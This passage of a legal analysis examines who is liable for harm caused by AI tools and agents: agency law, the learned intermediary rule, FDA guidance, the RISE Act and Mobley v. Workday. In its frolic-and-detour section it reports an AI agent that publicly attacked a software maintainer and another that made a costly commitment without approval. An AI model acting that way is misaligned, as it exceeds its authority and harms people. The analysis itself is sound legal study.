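Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a firm should not get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. They would hold AI agents to objective standards, which do not require the system to have a mind, and make the people and companies using the agents responsible. Courts already apply such standards to people when they ask what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was actually thinking. Where the law requires proof of actual knowledge or intent, it often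 does so to protect human liberty, which they argue today's programs do not have.

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, would treat an algorithm as a corporate employee when the firm has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. He warns that some corporations are already automating work to limit their liability. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares agency with other analogies, such as products, animals and "electronic persons", and concludes that agency fits best and that respondeat superior follows from it. Such proposals need not give AI rights or duties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that attributing an AI system's conduct to people through agency achieves what advocates of AI personhood want without making the system a person.

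Kolt uses agency law only as a source of ideas and does not argue that it applies to AI agents. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for it afterwards. The hospital can pay, but its ability to prevent harm is limited because it has not seen the vendor's safety tests and cannot change the design.

All these proposals need a test for when a tool has done wrong, because respondeat superior makes an employer pay only for its employees' torts, not for every harm they cause. Suppose that people monitoring patients miss 100 of every 1,000 deteriorations, 40 of them through carelessness. A tool misses only 60, but a careful person would have caught 50 of those. If a court judges each miss by what a careful person would have seen, the hospital pays for 50 misses with the tool and 40 with people. The hospital might then keep using people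 to save on damages, even though they miss more deteriorations.

The present rule can distort the choice the other way. The hospital pays for the 40 careless misses by people, but it pays for the tool's misses only where the hospital's own carelessness caused them, which might be five of them. That gives it a reason to buy the tool even if the tool would miss 150 cases.

A court could avoid both problems by comparing the tool with human watchers over many cases instead of one at a time. But the patient would then need data that only the hospital and the vendor hold, and anyone injured by a tool that outperforms people on average would get nothing. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) lists criteria for a good liability model, including good outcomes and realistic prospects of adoption, and finds that most existing models fail them.

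### Control over a system that nobody can direct

Section 7.07 defines an employee as an agent whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. A hospital using a closed AI tool, for example, cannot tell it how to weigh a fast pulse against a normal temperature. Read literally, the definition excludes an AI system more clearly when its deployer can see and direct less of what it does.

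*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case about software that screens job applicants, the vendor is the employers' agent. Because the vendor is a company, and so a legal person, the problem that an AI is not a legal person does not arise. Chang relies on comments in the Restatement that a principal who never exercises a right of control still has it, and that someone can be an agent even if the principal cannot direct their professional judgement. Chang argues that employers keep the right of control because they can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the outputs and override individual decisions.

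American courts once refused to hold hospitals liable for negligent medical treatment by their staff, partly on the ground that a hospital could not direct how doctors practised. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), and hospitals now answer for the doctors they employ, although no manager can follow every step of a surgeon's reasoning. So opacity alone is not a good reason to deny that an employer has control.

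But the four powers Chang lists may prove too much, because a client has much the same powers over an independent contractor.

| Power | Hospital and its closed tool | Client and an outside plumber |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract | Stop licensing the tool | Dismiss the plumber |
| Reconfigure | Pick one of the vendor's two thresholds, and the wards | Pick the fittings, and the rooms |
| Audit | Compare scores with what happened to patients | Inspect the finished work |
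| Override | Let a nurse call a doctor whatever the score | Have someone else redo the job |

A hospital that employs a doctor has more control than this, since it can set her hours, require her to follow its protocols, send her for training and ask her to explain a decision. Chang acknowledges that some courts require more control before they call an agent an employee, and cites a 2020 Tenth Circuit decision that contrasts the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with a "much more significant and intrusive" right over employees. Chang thinks the right to control closes this gap, but it probably does not, because the rights in the table concern the vendor's results and barely cover its methods.

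The argument is more persuasive for the statute at issue in *Mobley*. American employment discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, so the vendor need only be an agent, and the lower level of control is enough for that. A patient who wants the hospital to pay for the vendor's carelessness must show the higher level of control.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares an AI system to an independent contractor when the user sets the goal and the system chooses the means. On this view, liability for a harmful choice of means should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the system such wide powers, and not automatically on the user. A hospital that is both user and deployer could therefore still be liable.

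Any test based on control also gives deployers a reason to have less of it. Kolt quotes a warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Diamantis (2020) deliberately accepts a similar result, and would spare a corporation that lacks enough control over an algorithm to fix it, because making the corporation pay would be unproductive. A hospital with a closed tool could claim that protection. Chang's version is better in one respect, since a hospital would gain nothing by leaving an audit right unused, though it could still gain by never asking for one.

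The enterprise-risk justification avoids this problem. It holds the hospital responsible for the tool because the hospital chose to use it to run its wards, however little it can see of the tool's workings. The hospital can then try to recover its losses from the vendor. This justification is a sound reason to adopt a new rule, but it does not make the tool an employee under the present rule.

### An agent that leaves its task

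Employers do not answer for everything employees do during working hours. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), the English judge Baron Parke said that a master is liable if his servant takes a detour on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still call this distinction "frolic and detour", and it could matter for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

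Yao proposes to apply the distinction using the agent's log, a timestamped record of its instructions, steps and actions. A court would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the act was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. If the agent pursued the user's goal by unauthorised means, Yao would apply the contractor analysis. If it took up a new goal that nobody had presented to the user, Yao would treat this as a frolic. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability for selling a system that could drift in this way without checking back.

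One of Yao's cases is fairly simple. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. This was a bad way of pursuing his goal, but it was still his goal, so Yao does not call it a frolic. (The dispute there was mainly about contract, where the law is further along. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of it.)

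A case from February 2026 is more difficult. Scott Shambaugh, an open-source software maintainer, reported on his blog that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog. He gave it few further instructions and did not read the post before it was published. Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's original delegation was ordinary, the writing of the attack moved towards drift, and its publication raises a question about design, because the system did not require a person to approve the post.

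The idea of a frolic does not fit this incident well. Under section 7.07, an employee is outside the scope of employment during an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who leaves his route to visit a friend fits that description, but software has no private life, and the attack grew out of work the operator had assigned. Even if a court called it a departure, the reasoning in *Bushey* would count against the operator, because harmful posts are a characteristic risk of letting an agent write about other people with no one reading the drafts.

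A frolic exception would also most favor the operators who supervise least. Kolt quotes a related objection by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. Yao leaves the operator in Shambaugh's case some responsibility, depending on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. Ordinary negligence law already covers that responsibility without comparing the AI to an employee.

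The hospital's warning score only produces a number and an alert, so it cannot leave its task. The problem would arise if a hospital let an agent order tests or reassign beds. If the agent discharged one patient early to make room for another, it would still be pursuing the hospital's goal of freeing beds, and the hospital would have a weak case for calling the discharge a frolic.

### Two rejections of "the AI did it"

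In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that a chatbot, rather than the firm using it, is responsible for what it tells customers. Jake Moffatt, booking flights after his grandmother's death, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, so it refused him the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

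The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. Its reasoning is still useful because it did not apply vicarious liability. It found that Air Canada itself had been negligent in failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, even though the airline had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked.

A patient could use the same reasoning against a hospital whose chatbot gave him the wrong instructions for taking a drug. It would help him less if the hospital's AI failed to predict that he would get worse. Anyone could check the airline chatbot's answer against the airline's published policy, but no document lists which patients will get worse. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report a similar English position on chatbots, under which an organisation may be liable if it presents the chatbot as speaking for it or represents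 that the output is accurate. They advise organisations to tell users that the output may be wrong, but such a warning would do little for a ward patient, who never sees the AI's score.

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the operator in a case like Shambaugh's were sued in California, it could therefore hardly argue that the agent had acted on its own, though it could still argue that the developer should bear a larger share of the damages.

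AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. If the patient in the example sued in California, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the tool acted autonomously when it missed him. He would still have to prove that a reasonable hospital would have tested the tool separately on surgical patients, and the hospital could argue that it would not.

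## The learned intermediary rule: whether an expert in between relieves the maker

The patient in the example may also want to sue the vendor for not warning anyone that the tool was weak on surgical patients. The vendor could answer that it owed its warnings to the hospital's clinicians, not to him. That answer relies on the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed for prescription drugs and medical devices.

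### What the maker of a drug must do

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes the rule in its classic form. A manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing clinician has met its duty to the patient, and the clinician must then inform the patient. A clinician who doesn't may be liable for malpractice or for treating the patient without informed consent. The rule covers only claims about warnings, so a patient can still sue a manufacturer over a badly designed or contaminated drug.

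In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a much-cited explanation of the rule, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described the doctor's choice of drug as "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The court assumed that the doctor understands the drug's risks, knows the patient and decides for herself. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, adds the practical reason that manufacturers once had no workable way to warn patients directly.

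The warning must be adequate, meaning clear and strong enough for a reasonable doctor to understand the danger. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) gives the example of a model, trained mainly on data from White patients, that recommends the wrong dose of a cancer drug for a Black patient. If the labelling did not say that the model might be unreliable for patients who are not White, the patient may have a claim for failure to warn. Telling clinicians to use their own judgement would probably not be enough, because it gives them no reason to be more careful with this patient than with anyone else.

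The patient must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court made this easier. Xu explains that a patient can show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have prescribed it. This would not help the patient in the example much, since nobody asked him whether he wanted a score, and a patient who learned that the score misses people would ask for more checks rather than refuse the score. He would do better to argue that the hospital would have kept manual scoring on the surgical ward if it had known.

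### When the maker must warn the patient

*Reyes* was itself an exception to the rule. A nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave a baby girl oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. Because no doctor had weighed the risk for her, the court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached her family.

Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) states this as a general test. The manufacturer may rely on health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following the warning. If the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that they are not, it must warn the patient.

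Massachusetts made an exception to the rule in 1985, requiring makers of contraceptive pills to warn users directly, because women actively choose the pills and may see a doctor about them only once a year. New Jersey made one in 1999 for drugs advertised to the public. West Virginia's highest court rejected the rule entirely in 2007, but the legislature restored it in 2016.

### The nurse as intermediary

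The most common objection to applying the rule to a closed tool is that the clinician does not understand the risk. Etkin and Joralemon note that scholars doubt whether a physician can meaningfully act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. Xu argues that with a language model the developer is better placed than the clinician to notice a fluent but false answer, which reverses the assumption behind the rule.

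The objection is weaker than it seems, because a warning can be useful even when nobody understands the mechanism. A doctor can act on a warning that a drug damages the liver in one patient in 1,000, and more often in heavy drinkers. The equivalent for the ward tool would be its miss rate at each threshold and a list of the kinds of patient it wasn't tested on. The vendor could supply both without disclosing the model. Opacity is a more serious obstacle when a weakness is so rare that nobody has found it, but nobody could have warned of that weakness, and the Restatement requires warnings only about foreseeable risks.

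The assumption that the clinician knows the patient fits the nurse well, because she could see him and hear that he felt unwell, while the tool had only his record. But a doctor decides on a drug for each patient, whereas the tool scores everyone on the ward without anyone deciding patient by patient whether to rely on it. In that respect it resembles the vaccine in *Reyes*. Nearly all cases produce no alert, and nothing prompts the nurse to think about those scores.

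Whether clinicians exercise independent judgment is less clear. The handbook chapter argues that malpractice law gives doctors a reason to. A doctor who prescribes the standard treatment is usually safe from liability, but following an AI recommendation to depart from it removes that protection, so doctors have an incentive to use AI only as confirmation. That incentive does little when the tool fails to raise an alert, because the doctor has no recommendation to review, and a nurse who is used to the tool may also suffer from automation bias. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence, not just a human's presence.

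Clinicians can easily check for some errors if they have a few minutes. In Xu's hypothetical case, a language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, a sign of poor kidney function. The drug's label recommends half that dose for patients who meet two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. The model's output includes a made-up guideline that contradicts the label, and a hurried physician approves the dose. The physician could have found the error by reading the label. A low deterioration score comes with no source to look up, so a doctor can check it only by examining the patient.

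If a court decided that the nurse could not act as an intermediary, the Restatement would instead require the maker to warn the patient. That could help him win his case, but the warning would hardly have made him safer. He had already told the nurse that he felt unwell, and a table of miss rates would have been much more useful to the hospital, which chose the threshold and wrote the nurses' instructions, than to him.

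### Warning the hospital

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon who used it. The surgeon had removed a man's prostate with the company's da Vinci robot in his first unsupervised operation with it. The patient suffered serious complications and later died. The company argued that it had done enough by warning the surgeon about patients like this one. A jury found for the company, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury about the duty to warn the hospital. The court reasoned that a hospital that buys such a machine and decides who may use it needs to know its dangers.

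This reasoning applies even better to a deterioration tool than to a robot, because a surgeon chooses to use the robot on a particular patient, whereas the hospital makes most of the choices that matter on the ward. The decision rests on Washington's product liability statute, though, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Warning the hospital also increases its own legal risk, because ignoring a vendor's warning about surgical patients would be strong evidence of negligence.

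How far a hospital must investigate on its own is less clear. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants that the handbook chapter discusses, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for an implant the physician had chosen. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety. The judges thought such a duty would be unwise if hospitals only repeated the regulator's work with less data. That concern applies to general studies of a tool, but not to checking how the tool performs on the hospital's own surgical patients, which no regulator would do.

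Court decisions about software rarely reach the learned intermediary rule. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed 51 American decisions about injuries involving software, very little of which was AI. Patients blamed software that managed their care, clinicians who had relied on a program's advice, or the software in devices such as surgical robots. A patient who sues over a complex device usually has to identify the flaw, which is harder when the model is closed.

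The handbook chapter gives another reason why claims fail. Most courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health-care software, apparently because they see it as advice to a physician, who makes the decision. The physician's role can therefore protect the maker even before a court asks whom the maker should have warned. Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, argues that opacity can make it impossible to tell a design defect from a clinician's carelessness, and proposes holding the physician, the health system and the developer jointly liable. The patient would not have to prove which of them was at fault, but a careful hospital would have to pay for harm caused by a careless vendor whenever the vendor could not.

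### AI that advises the patient directly

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that reaches patients through a clinician from AI that advises them directly. The learned intermediary rule may still protect the developer of the first kind, such as a dosing tool in a hospital's records system. The reason for that protection doesn't apply to a chatbot on a patient's phone, because there is no clinician in between.

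In one study, ChatGPT said that patients could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, with the heart drug verapamil, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of its answers.

It is unclear which legal claim such a patient would have. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a design-defect claim, despite the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal.

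A New York bill would instead place liability on the chatbot's "proprietor". The bill would bar proprietors from giving advice through a chatbot that only a licensed professional may give (Yolin 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The term covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not an outside developer that only licenses the technology to them. A hospital that put a chatbot licensed from a developer on its website would be a proprietor, while the developer, which knows far more about the chatbot's errors, would be exempt.

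Etkin and Joralemon think ordinary malpractice law could also come to require doctors to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. American hospitals and clinics already have to ask what patients take, but not what they have stopped taking, or are thinking of taking, on a chatbot's advice.

Some systems fall between the two pathways. Xu imagines a clinic whose chatbot assesses patients' suicide risk, with clinicians reviewing its output only above a certain level of risk. They accept 99% of its "low-risk" results, and one of those patients dies. Xu would treat the chatbot as nearly autonomous, because in Xu's scheme the developer's liability grows as meaningful human review shrinks. The silent scores on the hospital ward get no more review than the chatbot's low-risk results, but there the hospital picked the higher threshold and so decided how many scores would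 go unreviewed. Holding the vendor liable for every unreviewed score would relieve the hospital of responsibility for that choice.

### Software that a professional can check

American device regulation raises a question close to the one behind the learned intermediary rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must work with ordinary medical information and must not process medical images, signals or patterns of readings. It must also support a professional's decision without replacing it, and enable her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them.

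The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. It recommends meeting the last one by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended patients, the inputs, and how and on what data the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

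A closed tool can fail the test even when the decision is not urgent. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly described its purpose and users. The software still counts as a device, because clinicians cannot find out which information it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables drove the recommendation.

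Software for urgent decisions automatically counts as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA's guidance lists as devices a program that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert staff, and another that raises an alarm for sepsis. The hospital's tool would almost certainly be a device too. The time frame of a prediction can determine whether the software counts as urgent. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine data may avoid FDA oversight, but the same software predicting trouble within 24 hours would not.

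The FDA issued the first version of the guidance on January 6, 2026 and a slightly corrected one on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it did so without asking for public comment, and quote the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Little has changed for urgent software since 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the limit on such software from one criterion to another and still did not define "time-critical". The agency also said nothing new about tools for patients, which remain devices.

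Xu argues that language models cannot pass the test because their actual basis is a probability distribution over words that no clinician can inspect, the explanations they write are further outputs, and their citations may be false. The FDA appears to interpret "basis" less strictly, since it asks for a summary of the method, which may be machine learning, along with the data and the results. On that reading, a well-documented opaque model might pass if its use was not urgent and it showed which information mattered for the patient.

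A court could treat a nurse as a learned intermediary even if the FDA thinks she cannot check an alert. The rule developed around drugs and devices, which the FDA regulates precisely because clinicians cannot verify them unaided. The rule depends on whether she can act on a warning about the product, whereas the FDA test concerns whether she can check a particular recommendation. The FDA's guidance still gives the patient useful evidence that the vendor had reason to know how little time nurses have, and so should have directed its warnings to the hospital.

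Classification as a medical device does not usually protect an AI system's vendor from lawsuits. The handbook chapter contrasts two decisions of the US Supreme Court. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) allows claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they were equivalent to existing ones. When the chapter appeared, almost all AI devices had been cleared as equivalent, and only three had passed the strictest review.

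### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. This would protect developers much more than the learned intermediary rule, which defeats only claims about warnings, because the immunity would also cover claims about negligent design.

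The definition of "developer" includes anyone who sells an AI product under its own name, so in the example both the vendor and the firm that trained the model would qualify. "Error" includes harmful omissions and failures to do what the product is claimed to do, which would cover the missing alert. A learned professional is a licensed person who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. A nurse would normally qualify, but the patient could argue that a nurse who merely accepted the absence of an alert exercised no independent judgment, so the immunity did not apply.

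To qualify for the immunity, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including the system prompt, text that the model receives but the user does not see. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

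The developer may redact the specification, but only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. The bill names no agency to check the justifications, so a court would probably look at them only after someone had been hurt.

Under the RISE Act's text, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, and it loses immunity only if a missed update causes a harm after the deadline. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) leaves out the requirement of harm and reports that a developer who misses the deadline loses the shield. If the vendor discovered the rare failure from the earlier example, which would occur about 180 times a year across 100 hospitals, about 15 more patients would be affected during the 30 days. The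 vendor would be immune for all of them unless its delay was reckless.

The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. Where it applies, it overrides state law, but it does not protect the hospital as a user of the tool. In the earlier example of a $1 million award, the patient could collect nothing from the vendor or the developer. Depending on the state, he would either lose their $400,000 share or collect it from the hospital.

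*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, supports the bill by arguing that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Under the bill, professionals would remain responsible for their advice and would get the information they need to judge a tool. The senator denies that the bill gives developers blanket immunity, since they must make disclosures to qualify.

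Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose team advised on the drafting, tentatively endorsed the bill. VentureBeat reports that he had three reservations: a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and firms might redact too much. The first matters less to a hospital than it might seem, because a vendor that kept its specification secret would still be liable to the patient.

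The bill has not moved since. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it as before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* showed no cosponsors that spring. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would instead make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

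### What a model card tells a professional

The bill would relieve the developer of liability in return for information, which is fair only if that information lets a professional catch errors. The table compares the documents the bill requires with what the FDA recommends for software that a professional can check.

| What the hospital or nurse needs to know | RISE Act documents | FDA recommendations |
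|---|---|---|
| How often the tool is wrong overall | Performance metrics | Results of validation studies |
| Which patients it serves badly | Known limitations | Data and results that show untested groups |
| Whether a reading was missing for this patient | Not required | A notice in the output |
| Why this patient's score is low | Not required | How the logic applied to this patient |
| How well it works at this hospital | Not required | Not required |

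A model card would have helped the hospital with the first two. If the card had disclosed that the vendor never tested the tool on surgical patients, the hospital could have kept the tool off the surgical ward. But the bill requires only that a card meet industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a vendor could comply by reporting a single average if all the others do.

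A card can mislead a hospital about its own patients even if the maker fills it in honestly. Patel and colleagues found that Epic reported much higher accuracy for its sepsis model than outside studies did. A card with Epic's figures would have met the bill's call for performance metrics, but a doctor who relied on it would have trusted the model too much.

The nurse is unlikely to read the card during a night shift with eight patients. The people who choose the threshold, plan the local test and write the ward's instructions can use it, and they do that work weeks earlier. Many are analysts and managers, who may not be licensed professionals. The bill would not oblige the vendor to help them test the tool on the hospital's own records. The vendor would have to tell them about misses at other hospitals only after recognising those misses as a new and material failure mode.

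## Whether the vendor or the deployer made the decision: the first judgments

The learned intermediary rule assumes that a professional uses her own judgment in deciding how a product is used on the person it affects. Courts have begun to examine a similar assumption in cases about employers, landlords, lenders and drivers, where they must settle whether the person who acted on a machine's output made the decision or the firm that supplied the machine did. None of these judgments concerns a hospital, but they are a useful guide to how a court might divide responsibility between a hospital and its vendor.

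### A job applicant sues the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using personnel software from Workday, an American supplier. He got none of them. By his account, he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

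A rejection from one employer proves very little, and only Workday's software had handled all of Mobley's applications. But American employment discrimination statutes bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday is a software company. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. The court allowed him to try again.

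In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main part of the new complaint go ahead that July. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a firm can be one if employers hand it work they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision, recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". The rejections in the middle of the night made this allegation plausible.

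Judge Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, its maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. But she saw no reason to treat software differently from people doing the same job. In 1982 a federal appeals court had held an outside administrator liable for a retirement plan that paid women less than men. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that made the same calculations.

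The judge also worried that nobody would be liable if the vendor were not. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening.

That argument is weaker for the claims that survived. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims were for *disparate impact*, which concerns a practice that harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever anyone intended. An applicant can bring such a claim against an employer that knew nothing of the bias, so someone would still be liable even if Workday were not. A better reason for letting Mobley sue the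 vendor is that no single employer could see a pattern spread across many employers.

At this stage the judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they make the claim plausible. So she did not find that Workday's tools had rejected anyone, or that they discriminate.

### A collective of older applicants

In May 2025 Judge Lin certified a preliminary nationwide collective for the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". People must opt in to join. According to her order, also titled *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the only consequence of preliminary certification is that the court approves a notice telling people about the lawsuit. The standard is again close to plausibility, and the defendant can ask the court to break up the collective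 once the evidence has been gathered.

Workday replied that it makes no recommendations. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off or ignore it. Judge Lin answered that the claim would stand even if no Workday tool could reject an applicant on its own, because a tool can take part in a decision in other ways. It also did not matter that employers used the grades differently, because the alleged injury was that older applicants had to compete "on unequal footing".

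The collective could be very large. According to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the period, though Chang gives the same figure as the number of applications processed. Either way, the figure is not the number of people AI rejected. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to features made by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform.

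### California law and the present state of the case

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and in June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss them. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. The judge disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the Act regulates. She also held that applicants living in other states could rely on the Act, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

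Direct liability helps applicants because they don't have to name an employer that discriminated. In 2024 Mobley accused Workday under California law of aiding discrimination by others, and the claim failed partly because he had not named any such employer. California's regulations also support direct liability. Since October 2025, Chang reports, they have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated decision system.

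The age claim depends on whether the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants sue over disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that only employees can. Judge Lin's view is that applicants can too. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. A later appeal could therefore end the collective's claim without any court deciding whether the software is biased.

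Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages.

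Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This makes Mobley's string of rejections weaker evidence against the AI, since a qualified person can evidently be rejected by many employers that weren't using those features. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so these outcomes don't show whether the features harm older people. Finding that out would require comparing rejection rates by age at the two groups of employers.

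The plaintiffs will have to make such a comparison without Workday's own bias tests, which a magistrate judge held privileged in May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the case is "far from a final merits decision" (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*).

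### A landlord's filter

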